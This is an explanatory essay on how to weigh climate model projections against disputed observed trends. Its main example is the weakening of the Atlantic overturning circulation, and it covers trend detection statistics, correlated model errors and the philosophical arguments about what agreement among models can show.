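# Forecasting from consensus projections when observed trends remain disputed

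## What separates a projection from a measured trend?

A projection is a statement of what will happen if a given scenario holds, such as how much the planet will warm if greenhouse gas emissions follow a certain path. An observed trend is a rate of change estimated from measurements. The two often point in the same direction, and then the difference matters little. It matters more when models agree on where something is heading but researchers still dispute how it is changing now. Climate scientists have worked on such cases for decades, and people who forecast the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) now face them too.

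The best-known example is the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north and returns cold water at depth. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, judged in 2013 and again in 2021 that this circulation will very likely weaken during the 21st century. Its assessment of the past was less stable. McCarthy and Caesar (2023) recount in *Can we trust projections of AMOC weakening based on climate models* that the IPCC first found no observational evidence of a long-term decline, then in 2019 had medium confidence that the circulation had weakened since 1850–1900, and by 2021 had only low confidence in a 20th-century decline. Robson, who took part in the 2021 assessment, expresses high confidence in a future decline and low confidence in a past one in *Has The Atlantic Ocean Circulation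 Been In Long-term Decline?*. This difference in confidence can be reasonable because a projection and a measured trend are different kinds of claim.

### Projection, forecast and extrapolation

An extrapolation extends the past record forward, usually along a straight line or a constant growth rate, and needs no account of why the quantity is changing. A projection needs a model of the causes and a scenario to feed into it. The IPCC's *Glossary* defines a climate projection as the simulated response to a scenario of future emissions, concentrations and land use, and adds that the assumptions behind the scenario "may or may not be realized". A forecast is a statement of what will in fact happen, so it has to include the chance of each scenario. (Climate scientists also expect a forecast to start from the present state of the ocean and atmosphere, which matters mostly for the first few years.)

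How much hangs on the scenario is easiest to see in the numbers. Lee, Marotzke and colleagues, in *Future Global Climate*, the projections chapter of the IPCC's 2021 report, compare the average temperature of 2081–2100 with that of 1995–2014. In their lowest-emissions scenario the world is very likely 0.2°C to 1.0°C warmer, and in their highest 2.4°C to 4.8°C. These ranges do not even touch. Anyone who wants a single probability for some outcome, say warming of more than 2°C over that period, has to combine the scenarios:

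$$P(\text{outcome}) = \sum_s P(\text{outcome} \mid s)\,P(s)$$

Climate models supply the first factor on the right, the chance of the outcome given scenario $s$. The second factor, the chance of the scenario itself, depends on what humanity decides to do. Lee and colleagues treat their scenarios as possible sets of decisions and do not rank any as more probable than another. They report that researchers have no agreed way to assign such probabilities and have debated whether one can exist. As a result, researchers usually leave the sum incomplete.

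Forecasters don't need to weight the scenarios where they barely differ. For 2021–2040, the chapter puts the chance that average warming reaches 1.5°C above 1850–1900 at more than one half in all five scenarios, and at 90% or more in the highest-emissions scenario. Any weighted average of these chances also exceeds one half, so a forecaster can call the outcome more likely than not, provided that actual emissions stay within the range the five scenarios cover.

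Scenarios also contain conditions that readers tend to miss. Unless they note otherwise, Lee and colleagues assume no major volcanic eruption this century, though they judge that at least one is likely and that it would cool the planet for several years. A projection may rest on a condition that its authors expect to fail, as long as they state it, but readers who take the result for a forecast misread it. Assumed conditions also matter when scoring old projections. The IPCC finds past projections of surface temperature broadly consistent with what followed, especially after assessors allow for differences between the greenhouse gases and other drivers that modellers assumed and those that occurred.

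Extrapolation and projection can give different dates for the same event. In 2018 the IPCC assumed that warming would continue at its current rate and estimated that it would likely pass 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052. Three years later, Lee and colleagues put the central estimate in the early 2030s for every scenario but the highest. They attribute about half of the difference to near-term warming, which in most scenarios is faster than the IPCC had assumed. The other half arose because researchers had raised their estimate of how much the planet had already warmed.

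### The trend is an estimate too

As that revision shows, nobody observes a trend directly. An everyday example can explain most of the terms.

Suppose a woman starts eating a pastry every morning on top of her usual meals, and it adds 0.05 kg a day to her weight. Her bathroom scale will not show this gain clearly, because her weight also varies from day to day with water, salt and the time she eats dinner, with a standard deviation of, say, 0.8 kg. The gain of 0.05 kg a day is the forced response, the part of a change that an outside driver produces. The day-to-day variation is internal variability, the fluctuations that a system produces without any change in its drivers.

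She weighs herself every morning and fits a straight line through the readings. If the swings on different days are independent, the standard error of the slope after $n$ readings, with $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the swings, is

$$\text{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{12}{n(n^2-1)}}$$

After 14 days this error is 0.053 kg a day, slightly more than the 0.05 kg a day that the pastry adds. About one time in six, her fitted line will slope downward even though she is gaining weight. After 56 days the error is 0.0066 kg a day and the gain is unmistakable. Making the record four times as long cuts the error by a factor of eight. This is why short records make trends so hard to measure, and why a few more years of data can settle a dispute that looked hopeless.

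Trends in real records are less certain than the formula implies. A salty weekend raises several readings in a row, so 14 readings hold less information than 14 independent ones would. In the climate, such runs can last for decades. Lee and colleagues note that for many quantities, even multi-decadal trends contain substantial internal variability.

The start date also matters. If the woman begins her record on the morning after a wedding dinner, her first reading is too high and the line understates her gain. The Atlantic record has a similar problem, so two different findings can both be true. MCCIP's *Ocean circulation*, a summary from a British partnership on marine climate impacts, reports an observed decline of one sverdrup (a million cubic metres of water per second) per decade since 2004, while Robson reports large variability and no discernible long-term trend since about 1980.

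A change of instrument can also distort a measured trend. If she replaces her scale in the third week with one that reads a kilogram light, the line bends downward, and she can't detect the error from the new scale's readings alone, no matter how many she takes.

On day 14 she still has good reason to say she will be heavier by summer if she keeps eating the pastries, but almost all of her evidence so far comes from the calorie count rather than the scale.

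### Ensembles, and the errors they miss

Suppose she looks up six weight calculators online and enters the same extra calories in each. Together they form an ensemble, a set of models or model runs whose spread people read as a sign of uncertainty. The six answers may be close together, but if every calculator converts surplus calories into body weight at a fixed rate forever, they will all overstate the gain over a year, because a heavier body burns more energy. Adding a seventh calculator with the same rule would not reduce this error. This is structural uncertainty, which is error that comes from how a model or measurement is built and does not shrink with more data of the same kind. The scale that reads a kilogram light has a structural fault too, in its measurements.

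What the spread of a climate ensemble means depends on how modellers build it. If they run one model many times from slightly different starting states, the spread shows only internal variability. Lee and colleagues do this with 50 runs of a Canadian model. The middle 90% of those runs span slightly less than 0.4°C in the global temperature of any given year, and some other models give up to about 0.6°C. Modellers can also vary the uncertain settings inside one model, or use many different models. Using many models captures the differences between them, but according to the IPCC definition of an ensemble, systematic errors remain, and only comparison with observations can expose them.

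Assessors therefore discount the spread of model results. By default, Lee and colleagues take the range that holds the middle 90% of results and claim only that the real value is "likely" to fall within it, which on the IPCC's scale means a chance of at least 66%. They set this discount by judgement rather than by formula, to allow for the possibility that reality falls outside the models' range a good deal more often than the models alone would suggest. For global temperature, they had more evidence, including the warming already measured, and their assessed range was narrower than the raw spread of the models.

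### Who or what agrees

The word "consensus" covers two different things, and a reader of projections should ask which one is on offer.

Agreement among models is a count of how many give similar results. Lee and colleagues, for example, mark a regional change as robust on their maps if at least two thirds of the models project a change larger than internal variability and at least 80% of the models agree on its sign. The count can be misleading because some models share whole components, so their results are not independent.

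Expert agreement is a shared judgement reached after weighing all the evidence, including model results, and it need not match what the models project. The generation of models behind the 2021 report projected more warming than the previous one, partly because more of them were highly sensitive to carbon dioxide, and the assessors declined to adopt their full range. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, that estimates stay too close to earlier published values, and that experts underestimate structural uncertainty. They suggest that each author write down a private estimate before the discussion starts. If all the experts based their opinions on the same models, their agreement would add little evidence to the model results.

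### Likelihood and confidence

The same guidance note sets out the two scales that the IPCC uses to grade its findings, and its 2021 report still follows them. Likelihood expresses a probability:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
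| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The terms overlap, so an outcome with a 95% chance is "likely" as well as "very likely". Authors sometimes add finer terms, such as "more likely than not" for anything above 50%.

Confidence describes how well supported a finding is. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and the degree of agreement as low, medium or high. They then use both ratings to judge confidence on a five-level scale from very low to very high. Mastrandrea and colleagues stress that confidence is not a probability. Earlier IPCC guidance attached numbers to it, so the same words mean something different in older reports.

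Likelihood and confidence need separate scales because a person can have very high confidence that a fair coin is about as likely as not to land heads. Under the guidance note, authors may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they know nothing about an event. The IPCC uses both scales when it says that the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide is very likely between 2°C (high confidence) and 5°C (medium confidence). The confidence ratings show that the evidence is weaker for the upper limit than for the lower one, which the range alone would not show.

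How much authors should say depends on how much they know. If they can establish only the sign of a change, the guidance tells them to grade that and to explain why they do not expect the opposite. With more knowledge they can give an order of magnitude, then a range, then a probability, and at best a full distribution. A single change can therefore carry several grades, as the Atlantic circulation does:

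- **Sign.** Lee and colleagues call weakening over this century very likely.
- **Size.** The Greek newspaper To Vima reports a model average of 32 ± 37% weakening by the end of the century, relative to 1850–1900, in a middle scenario. That interval runs from a slight strengthening to a loss of more than two thirds. Global Tipping Points' *Atlantic circulation* (2023) gives the IPCC's confidence in the magnitude as low.
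- **Timing.** Confidence in when the decline will come is low too. On the separate question of a collapse, van Westen (2024) cites the IPCC's medium confidence that none will occur before 2100.

"Scientists are confident about the Atlantic circulation" is thus true or false depending on which of these the speaker has in mind.

Confidence in a measured trend can differ from confidence in a projection. Global surface temperature has a clear upward trend and a confident projection of further warming by the end of the century in all five of the IPCC's main scenarios. The trend in the Atlantic circulation is disputed, but the projection is confident, at least about the direction of change. Growth in the computing power used to train the largest AI models is well measured, but its continuation is uncertain because it depends on investment, chips and electricity, and it could stop for reasons absent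 from the past record.

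## How can future change be more certain than the present trend?

Ten days of thermometer readings in early March may well show Stockholm getting colder. Anyone who lives there can still be nearly certain that July will be warmer than March. Their confidence comes from knowing that the sun climbs higher each week and warms the ground, not from the readings. Ten days is too short for this slow warming to stand out from the daily swings in temperature, but by July the warming has added up while the swings have stayed about the same size.

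A projection can deserve more confidence than the measured trend when three conditions are all met. First, researchers have a causal argument for the change that does not depend on the disputed record. Second, the driver keeps pushing in one direction while the noise stays the same size. Third, the record is so short that the noise could hide a real change. If a long record showed no trend, that would be evidence against the projection.

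### How long a trend can stay hidden

Suppose that greenhouse gases weaken an ocean circulation by 0.5 sverdrups (Sv) per decade, and that the yearly average fluctuates around this decline with a standard deviation of 1.5 Sv. Weak years tend to follow weak years, so suppose also that the correlation between one year's fluctuation and the next (the lag-one autocorrelation) is 0.5. These numbers are invented but plausible for the Atlantic.

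The formula for the woman and her bathroom scale assumed that the swings on different days were independent. Here they are not, and the standard error of the trend needs an extra factor:

$$\text{SE} \approx \sigma\sqrt{\frac{12}{n(n^2-1)}}\,\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the lag-one autocorrelation, and $\sigma$ and $n$ now refer to years instead of days. With $\rho = 0.5$ the extra factor is about 1.7, which means that three years of measurements hold roughly as much information as one independent year. Multiplying the result by ten turns it into sverdrups per decade:

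| Length of record | Standard error (Sv per decade) | Trend divided by standard error | Chance that the fitted line slopes upward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1.0 | 0.5 | 31% |
| 40 years | 0.36 | 1.4 | 8% |
| 60 years | 0.19 | 2.6 | 0.5% |
| 80 years | 0.13 | 4.0 | less than 0.01% |

The circulation weakens at the same rate in every row. After 20 years the standard error is twice as large as the trend, and almost one in three records of that length would show the circulation strengthening. Researchers often call a trend detected only when it reaches about two standard errors, which takes about 50 years here.

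The standard errors in the table also apply to future trends, because they measure how widely natural fluctuations scatter actual trends around the forced trend. Someone who knows from physics that the forced trend is −0.5 Sv per decade can therefore be almost sure of a decline over the next 80 years, but much less sure of one over the next 20.

Nobody knows the forced trend exactly, and a longer horizon does not reduce this uncertainty. Suppose model estimates range from −0.2 to −0.8 Sv per decade. Over 80 years, the total loss would be between 1.6 and 6.4 Sv. Every value in this range is a decline, but the largest is four times the smallest, so the sign of a change can be close to certain while its size remains very uncertain.

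The formula is an approximation that works best for long records, and it assumes that fluctuations fade within a few years. Natural swings that last for decades would make the trend take longer to detect, as would stronger noise. If the noise were 3 Sv instead of 1.5 Sv, the trend would reach only two standard errors after 80 years.

Climate models offer a rough check. McCarthy and Caesar calculated the trend of the Atlantic circulation in each of 135 runs of the newer generation of models, which was used for the IPCC's 2021 report. The standard deviation of the trends was 1.00 Sv per decade over the 15 years from 1985 to 2000, 0.43 over the 35 years from 1950 to 1985, and 0.21 over the whole 20th century. The spread shrinks as the period gets longer, but only by a factor of about five between 15 and 100 years, where the formula gives 17. One likely reason is that the models also disagree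 about the forced response, which a longer record doesn't average out. Slow natural swings would have a similar effect.

From 1998 to 2012, the Earth's surface warmed more slowly than it had over the longer period since 1951. *Human Influence on the Climate System* (Eyring, Gillett and colleagues), a chapter of the 2021 report, attributes the slowdown to natural fluctuations, above all in the Pacific, together with changes in the sun and in volcanic activity. Better datasets later raised the measured trend for those years, and the ocean kept gaining heat throughout. Strong warming followed, and 2016–2020 became the warmest five-year period since at least 1850. A forecaster who relied on the physics would have predicted this warming better than one who extended the slower trend.

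### Why the Atlantic circulation should weaken

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) depends on surface water in the far north of the Atlantic becoming cold and salty enough to sink. The water then flows back south at depth. As Robson explains, global warming heats the northern surface water and melts ice, which adds fresh water. Both changes make the surface water less dense, so less of it sinks and the circulation slows.

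The slowdown can also reinforce itself. *Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland ice sheet melt*, a 2026 modelling paper, describes the salt-advection feedback, in which a weaker circulation carries less salt north and the northern water becomes even lighter.

According to McCarthy and Caesar, the earliest climate models in the mid-1980s already produced a slowdown in response to rising carbon dioxide. This was about 20 years before continuous measurements began, so those models could not have been fitted to the measured trend. The argument still relies on models for its numbers, because physical reasoning gives the direction of the effect but not whether it is large compared with everything else that changes the circulation.

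*Past, present, and future variability of Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Coquereau, Sévellec and colleagues, 2026) divides the variance in the circulation's modelled strength into parts that come from differences between models, emissions scenarios, runs of the same model, and years. The analysis covers ten models, three of which have 25 to 40 runs each, and three scenarios, and uses a moving 30-year window. It estimates how much each source contributes by averaging the results over that source, such as over the runs, and measuring how much the variance falls.

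Apart from differences between models, internal variability dominates from 1850 until late in the 20th century. In the three models with many runs, the component that mostly captures it makes up about 80% of the variance left after excluding those differences. Change over time becomes more important once the modelled decline begins. The scenarios differ little until about 2050, then diverge quickly. A forecaster who accepts these models can therefore ignore the choice of scenario for the next few decades, as with near-term warming.

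Coquereau and colleagues find that internal variability (the noise) becomes smaller as the circulation weakens, and that the reduction is greater under higher emissions. The worked example assumed constant noise, so in this respect it slightly understated how clearly the decline would stand out. However, most models underestimate how much the real circulation varies from year to year and decade to decade.

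### What the measurements show

The RAPID array, a line of instruments across the Atlantic at about 26°N, has monitored the circulation continuously since 2004. The flow fell steeply at first. Eyring and colleagues report that it was 2.9 Sv weaker in 2008–2012 than in 2004–2008, and still 2.5 Sv weaker in 2012–2017. *A pause in the weakening of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* reports that the weakening then paused, and gives an average flow of 16.7 Sv for 2005–2021. According to *Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland ice sheet melt*, two decades of data show only a marginally significant decline and aren't enough to separate a forced trend from natural variation.

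This is unsurprising given the worked example. MCCIP puts the decline since 2004 at one sverdrup per decade, twice the trend in the example. With the noise assumed there, a trend of that size would still be only one standard error from zero after 20 years.

The early fall was also much steeper than the models' average forced response over the same years. Most of it may have been a natural fluctuation, or the models may respond too weakly. Eyring and colleagues could not tell which, because the fall lies outside the range of trends that most models produce from any cause, forced or natural. They therefore had low confidence that human activity had contributed to it.

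Xing, Elipot and colleagues (2026), in *Meridionally consistent decline in the observed western boundary contribution*, combined measurements from four sets of moorings along the western edge of the North Atlantic, from 16.5°N to 42.5°N. Over the past two decades, the western contribution to the deep flow declined at all four latitudes, though a strengthening on the eastern side offset part of the loss. This agreement makes a local disturbance or a faulty instrument an unlikely explanation. But the record is still short, and a natural fluctuation across the whole basin could also appear at all four latitudes.

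For the years before 2004, researchers rely on scattered or indirect evidence. Ships measured the flow across the Atlantic in 1957, 1981, 1992, 1998 and 2004. The indirect evidence comes from proxies, quantities that should change along with the circulation. One is the surface temperature of the northern Atlantic compared with the rest of the globe, since a weaker circulation delivers less heat to that region. Others include the size of silt grains on the seabed and traces of past marine life.

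These sources agree with one another better than they agree with the models. McCarthy and Caesar compare them period by period:

- **1957–1992.** The ship measurements and the temperature proxy both indicate a weakening of nearly 1 Sv per decade. The models on average show a slight strengthening.
- **1993–2004.** The temperature proxy and a reconstruction from satellite data indicate a strengthening of about 0.5 Sv per decade. The models on average show a slight weakening, with a very wide range.
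- **After 2004.** The measurements and the models both show a weakening, but the models' average is smaller.

The circulation seems to have weakened, strengthened and weakened again, so the sign of its long-term trend depends on what it did before the 1980s, the period with the least evidence.

This explains why the IPCC kept changing its assessment of the past trend. In 2018, two independent studies in *Nature* concluded from proxies that the circulation had weakened by about 15% over the 20th century. The older models had also produced a small decline, so proxies and models at least agreed on the sign, and a year later the IPCC moved to medium confidence. In the newer models, however, the circulation strengthened on average until about 1985. Robson recounts that he and the other authors lowered the confidence to "low" in 2021 because the lines of evidence contradicted each other. The IPCC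 still judged future weakening very likely.

### Should a missed past lower confidence in the future?

McCarthy and Caesar do not accept this combination. "Low confidence in the past should mean lower confidence for the future!" they write. They see little reason to trust models about the 21st century if those models cannot reproduce the 20th. They add that the newer models fit the observations worse than the older ones did, despite improved treatment of clouds and aerosols, and that most of the models leave out processes such as the growing flow of meltwater from Greenland.

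This objection is serious, but how much it matters depends on why the models and the observations disagree. McCarthy and Caesar discuss several possible explanations, which have different consequences for the projection.

One possible explanation is aerosols, fine particles from pollution that reflect sunlight and make clouds brighter. They cool the surface of the northern Atlantic, which makes the water denser and strengthens the circulation. In the newer models, this effect outweighs that of greenhouse gases between 1940 and 1985. Eyring and colleagues link the difference between the older and newer models to the stronger aerosol effect in the newer ones. McCarthy and Caesar cite evidence that the models exaggerate the circulation's response to aerosols. If so, the models could be wrong about the 20th century and still be right about the response to greenhouse gases, which will be the main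 driver of change for the rest of this century.

This reply has a limit. In the models, cleaner air contributes to the decline after the mid-1980s, since removing aerosols also removes their strengthening effect. A model that exaggerates the effect of adding aerosols presumably exaggerates the effect of removing them, so its projected weakening over the next few decades would be somewhat too large, although the weakening that greenhouse gases cause would remain.

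The error may instead be in the observations. Robson notes that researchers tested the proxies in climate models, and in some cases calibrated them there, because they had no direct measurements. The proxies are therefore not independent evidence against the models. Later work adds to the doubts about temperature proxies in particular. *Regime shifts of AMOC-sea surface temperature relationship* (August 2026) finds that the link between the circulation and the surface temperature of the northern Atlantic changes over time, so the same cooling may indicate different amounts of weakening in different decades. Proxies also disagree with each other. In *Likely accelerated weakening of Atlantic overturning circulation emerges in optimal salinity fingerprint*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023) detect a weakening since the 1980s in the salinity of the South Atlantic but not in the usual temperature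 proxy from the north.

McCarthy and Caesar give two examples of better estimates ending such disputes. Estimates of sea level rise for most of the 20th century were higher than the models' results until researchers lowered them using improved statistical methods. Estimates of ocean warming were too low until researchers corrected known errors in a type of disposable thermometer. Both revisions brought the estimates closer to the models' results, though McCarthy and Caesar acknowledge that an analogy is not proof.

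The models and observations may also both be right, because the average of many model runs should not be expected to match the observations. Averaging cancels the natural fluctuations of the individual runs and leaves the forced response, whereas the real ocean had one particular series of fluctuations. Some evidence favours this explanation. When modellers start their simulations from the observed state of the ocean, the results show a weakening in the 1960s and a strengthening in the 1990s. In another experiment, the runs of a single model that best matched global temperature also had a declining circulation. However, this explanation requires large natural fluctuations, and most models make them too small. A later section discusses how to test formally whether a mismatch exceeds what chance allows.

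Researchers have since examined the missing meltwater more directly than any other part of the objection. *Weak 21st-century AMOC response to Greenland meltwater* (2026) describes simulations with an ocean model fine enough to represent eddies, the ocean's equivalent of weather systems. Under the highest-emissions scenario, meltwater from Greenland weakened the circulation by an extra 0.6 ± 0.2 Sv by 2100, which is small compared with the effect of warming alone. If this result is right, models that leave out Greenland's meltwater lose little accuracy before 2100. But the result comes from a single ocean model, and McCarthy and Caesar cite earlier work in which finer detail around the meltwater made the circulation respond much sooner.

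The proxies indicate that the circulation declined, while the newer models simulated it growing stronger. If the proxies are right and greenhouse gases caused the decline, the models may underestimate how sensitive the circulation is, as Robson warns, and it would then weaken more than they project. The projected weakening would have the wrong sign only if greenhouse gases had almost no effect on the circulation or strengthened it, and the disputed 20th-century record doesn't support either possibility.

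McCarthy and Caesar's doubts are therefore well founded about how far the circulation will weaken and whether it might collapse. Their case against "very likely" is weaker, because that phrase describes only the direction of change. Somewhat lower confidence may still be fair, because if natural fluctuations are much larger than in the models, they could hide the decline for several more decades, as doubling the noise did in the worked example.

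### Sign, size and collapse

The IPCC's "very likely" covers only the direction of the change, and the models differ widely on its size. In an interview for the European Geosciences Union blog post *Observational constraints help narrowing down uncertainty on the future of the AMOC* (2026), the oceanographer Didier Swingedouw says the models project a weakening of almost zero to about 70% by 2100. The models also disagree on the circulation's present strength. Eyring and colleagues report that estimates from the newer models range from 10 to 31 Sv at 26°N. Coquereau and colleagues find that differences between models are the largest source of uncertainty for most of the period from 1850 to 2100, even when each model is measured against its own 19th-century average, which removes the disagreement about initial strength.

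In a 2026 paper, Swingedouw, Valentin Portmann and others tried to narrow this range by using present-day measurements, such as sea-surface temperature and salinity, to correct the projections for errors in the models. They estimated a weakening of 51 ± 8% by 2100, with a stated probability of 90%. This decline is larger than the models' average, and the range is far narrower. In the EGU interview, Swingedouw concedes that the choice of ocean regions was partly subjective and that the team may have underestimated the errors in the measurements. David Thornalley, who led one of the two 2018 proxy studies, told Live Science in *'Nations need to prepare now'* (2026) that it remains uncertain how well models can simulate and predict changes in the circulation. The ±8% is best read as the method's error if its assumptions hold, and it does not cover a fault that all the models share.

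*Is the AMOC closer to collapse than thought?* (climatetippingpoints.info, 2026) describes news articles that confused the expected 51% weakening with a chance of more than 50% that the circulation will reach a tipping point this century. A circulation can lose half its strength without tipping, and the study that produced the 51% figure did not estimate the chance of tipping.

The evidence on whether the Atlantic overturning circulation could collapse is mixed. In *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes*, Baker, Bell and colleagues (2025) subjected 34 models to extreme greenhouse gas concentrations or extreme amounts of fresh water in the North Atlantic. A weakened circulation survived in every case. Winds over the Southern Ocean keep drawing deep water to the surface, and an equal amount of water has to sink somewhere else. The Atlantic circulation could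 stop completely only if enough water sank in the Pacific instead, and in the models too little did.

This is more persuasive because it rests on a physical reason as well as a count of models. But Eyring and colleagues mention emerging evidence that salinity errors make the Atlantic circulation too stable in the older models. If the newer models have the same fault, agreement among 34 of them is weaker evidence than it seems.

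In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) estimated a time of collapse from observations, without using climate models. A system close to a tipping point tends to recover more slowly from disturbances, so its fluctuations become larger and last longer. They looked for these signs in the observations. Their estimate depends on the historical record much more than climate models' projections do, so doubts about that record weaken it more.

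The end date of the simulations also matters, because most modelling centres still stop their runs at 2100. According to EGU, no newer-generation model shows a full collapse before then, but in some studies the flow in many models falls soon afterwards to below 5–6 Sv, a level associated with irreversible change in other simulations.

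## How much does agreement among models prove?

The Atlantic circulation weakened but survived in all 34 climate models that researchers subjected to extreme conditions. Agreement among models is evidence only to the extent that they could have erred independently. If each of these models could have done so, 34 matching results would be strong evidence. But if they all contain the same salinity error, they could all be wrong together, and a 35th model with that error would add almost nothing.

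### The effect of shared errors

Suppose a caretaker sets the thirty clocks in an office by a watch that is four minutes slow. Over the next few weeks, each clock drifts a little, some forwards and some backwards. Averaging their times removes most of the drift, but the average is still about four minutes slow.

The errors of climate models are also partly separate and partly shared. Suppose that each of $n$ models has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and that $\rho$ is now the correlation between the errors of any two models (earlier it was the correlation between successive years). The error of their average then has the variance

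$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{n^2}\left[n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2\right] = \sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right]$$

Adding models shrinks the part that contains $n$, but the part that is just $\rho$ stays. For independent models $\rho$ is zero and the variance is $\sigma^2/n$. Comparing the two expressions gives the effective number of models, which is how many independent models would have an equally accurate average:

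$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With 30 models and a correlation of 0.3, this is 30 divided by 9.7, or about three.

| Error correlation | 10 models | 30 models | 100 models | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

The effective number of models cannot exceed $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between models. At a correlation of 0.3, going from 30 models to 100 barely raises the effective number, while lowering the correlation to 0.1 more than doubles it.

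Shared errors also don't show up in the spread of the results, because they move all the models in the same direction. The variance among the models is on average only $\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. Treating the 30 models as independent, and their spread as their whole error, would give the average a standard error of $0.15\sigma$. The correct figure is $0.57\sigma$, almost four times as large. If the correlation were 0.9, the models would lie much closer together, with a spread of about a third of $\sigma$, but their average would be off by almost as much as a single model. Close agreement can therefore mean that the models are accurate or that they share most of their errors, and the spread alone isn't enough to tell which.

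Researchers have to compare the models with observations to estimate the correlation, and this is easy to get wrong. *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, 2019) reviews work in which two research teams concluded that even independent simulations should have an error correlation of 0.5. A model's error in a given year is its result minus the observed value, which includes the real climate's random fluctuation. Every model's error therefore includes that same fluctuation, and if it has the same variance as a model's own fluctuation, it makes up half the variance of each error. This means a correlation of 0.5 between yearly errors does not indicate a common fault. Long-term averages are a better test because the fluctuations mostly cancel, so the errors of independent models should be uncorrelated.

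### Why climate models err together

The main collections of climate models contain whatever institutions with enough money and interest submitted, and were not designed to sample the possibilities evenly. According to Abramowitz and colleagues, these institutions share scientific literature, ideas about how to represent a process, the datasets they check their models against, and sometimes whole sections of code. They also share parameterisations, the simplified formulas that stand in for clouds and other processes too small for a model's grid. Two models that use the same cloud formula therefore have the same errors from that formula.

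Modellers tune their models by adjusting uncertain settings until the results resemble observations, and many of them use the same observations. An error in those observations can then affect every model tuned to them, including models with no code in common.

Researchers can detect this kinship in the models' results. Abramowitz and colleagues describe a 2018 study that counted how many major components (atmosphere, ocean, land and sea ice) each pair of models shared. Even one identical component made two models' results measurably more alike. Other researchers grouped models only by their simulated temperature and rainfall, and the resulting family tree largely matched the history of shared components. If researchers ignore kinship and average only the best-performing models, the result is sometimes worse than the average of models chosen at random, presumably because several of the best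 are near-copies.

Some similarity is harmless, and all the models should use the same laws of fluid motion because those laws are well established. Models need to differ where the evidence leaves several options open, and which of those choices matter depends on the question. Two models with the same ocean component but different atmospheres may be near-duplicates for the Atlantic circulation and fairly independent for rainfall over India. An ensemble therefore has no single value of $\rho$, and the 0.3 in the example is only an illustration.

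For general use, Abramowitz and colleagues recommend using one model per institution. They would also remove near-copies from different institutions, but keep a second model from the same institution if it takes a clearly different approach. They warn that this rule may stop working as institutions copy more from each other. A later section covers more elaborate methods, which weight each model by its skill and independence.

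### Can agreement show that a result is true?

In *When Climate Models Agree*, the philosopher Wendy Parker (2011) asked when agreement among models would make a hypothesis about the future climate likely to be true, or at least justify much more confidence in it. She concluded that none of the arguments she examined worked for the climate models of the time.

One argument is that if at least one model in a group is probably right about a question, and all of them give the same answer, then that answer is probably right. The logic is sound, but it requires evidence that the group probably includes a model that is right. That would take either a group built to cover the range of plausible possibilities or a good record on similar questions. Climate ensembles were not built to cover that range, and nobody has a record of predicting a century of warming at greenhouse gas levels this high.

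A more modest argument is only that agreement should raise confidence. Agreement does this if it is much more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the models share a fault that would make them all agree on a false hypothesis. Agreement can then be at most ten times as probable if the hypothesis is true, so it can raise even odds to at most ten to one, a probability of about 91%. Only evidence that the fault is less likely can raise this limit, so adding more models with the same fault doesn't help.

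The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd (2015), in *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue*, argues that climate scientists have such evidence. Her example is 20th-century warming. In the IPCC's 2007 report, 14 models that included greenhouse gases produced 58 simulations of the century, and their average closely matched the measured warming of about 0.8°C. Five models with only natural influences, such as volcanoes, produced 19 simulations that also agreed with one another but came out too cool. Agreement alone therefore can't be what makes the greenhouse models credible.

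Lloyd points to three further kinds of support. The models that include greenhouse gases all share what she calls a causal core, the absorption and emission of heat by these gases, which John Tyndall demonstrated in the laboratory in the mid-19th century. The models use different and often incompatible formulas for clouds and ocean mixing, but most of these formulas are supported by some data of their own. The results also match observations in their geographical pattern and at different heights in the atmosphere, where a brighter sun would produce a different pattern of warming. If many combinations of reasonable assumptions give the correct result as long as they include the same core, their success probably comes from the core rather than from a lucky choice of cloud formula.

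The idea goes back to the ecologist Richard Levins, who compared varied models of the same population in the 1960s. Critics objected that comparing models with each other involves no data and so can't confirm anything. Lloyd replies that data bear on the assumptions and the core as well as on the final result. In the 10% example, she offers reasons to think a shared fault is improbable.

Her argument is convincing for the cause of past warming, but its weak point is that she treats the models as if researchers had drawn them at random, like separate experiments, though she acknowledges that they were simply the ones available. She also claims that any variety among the models adds support, but this leaves open how much. If two cloud formulas rest on the same flawed dataset, the difference between them could add very little.

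Lloyd and Parker disagree less than they seem to, because Lloyd asks what caused past warming and Parker asks about hypotheses for the future. A model can include the right cause of past warming and still be wrong about how large that cause's effect will be in the future.

The projected weakening of the Atlantic circulation meets only some of Lloyd's conditions. Its causal core, the effect of heat and fresh water on density, has support outside the models. But the newer models do not reproduce the 20th-century decline that the proxies indicate, so a match with the past is missing or at least disputed. The projection therefore depends more on physical reasoning than projections of global warming do.

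In *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, Dethier blames the questions people ask of the models more than the models themselves. He argues that agreement is a reliable sign of confirmation only if the competing hypotheses exclude each other. "The circulation will weaken" and "the circulation will not weaken" exclude each other, but "greenhouse gases weakened the circulation" and "natural fluctuations weakened the circulation" can both be true. Agreement on the effect of greenhouse gases would therefore not show how much of a past decline was natural.

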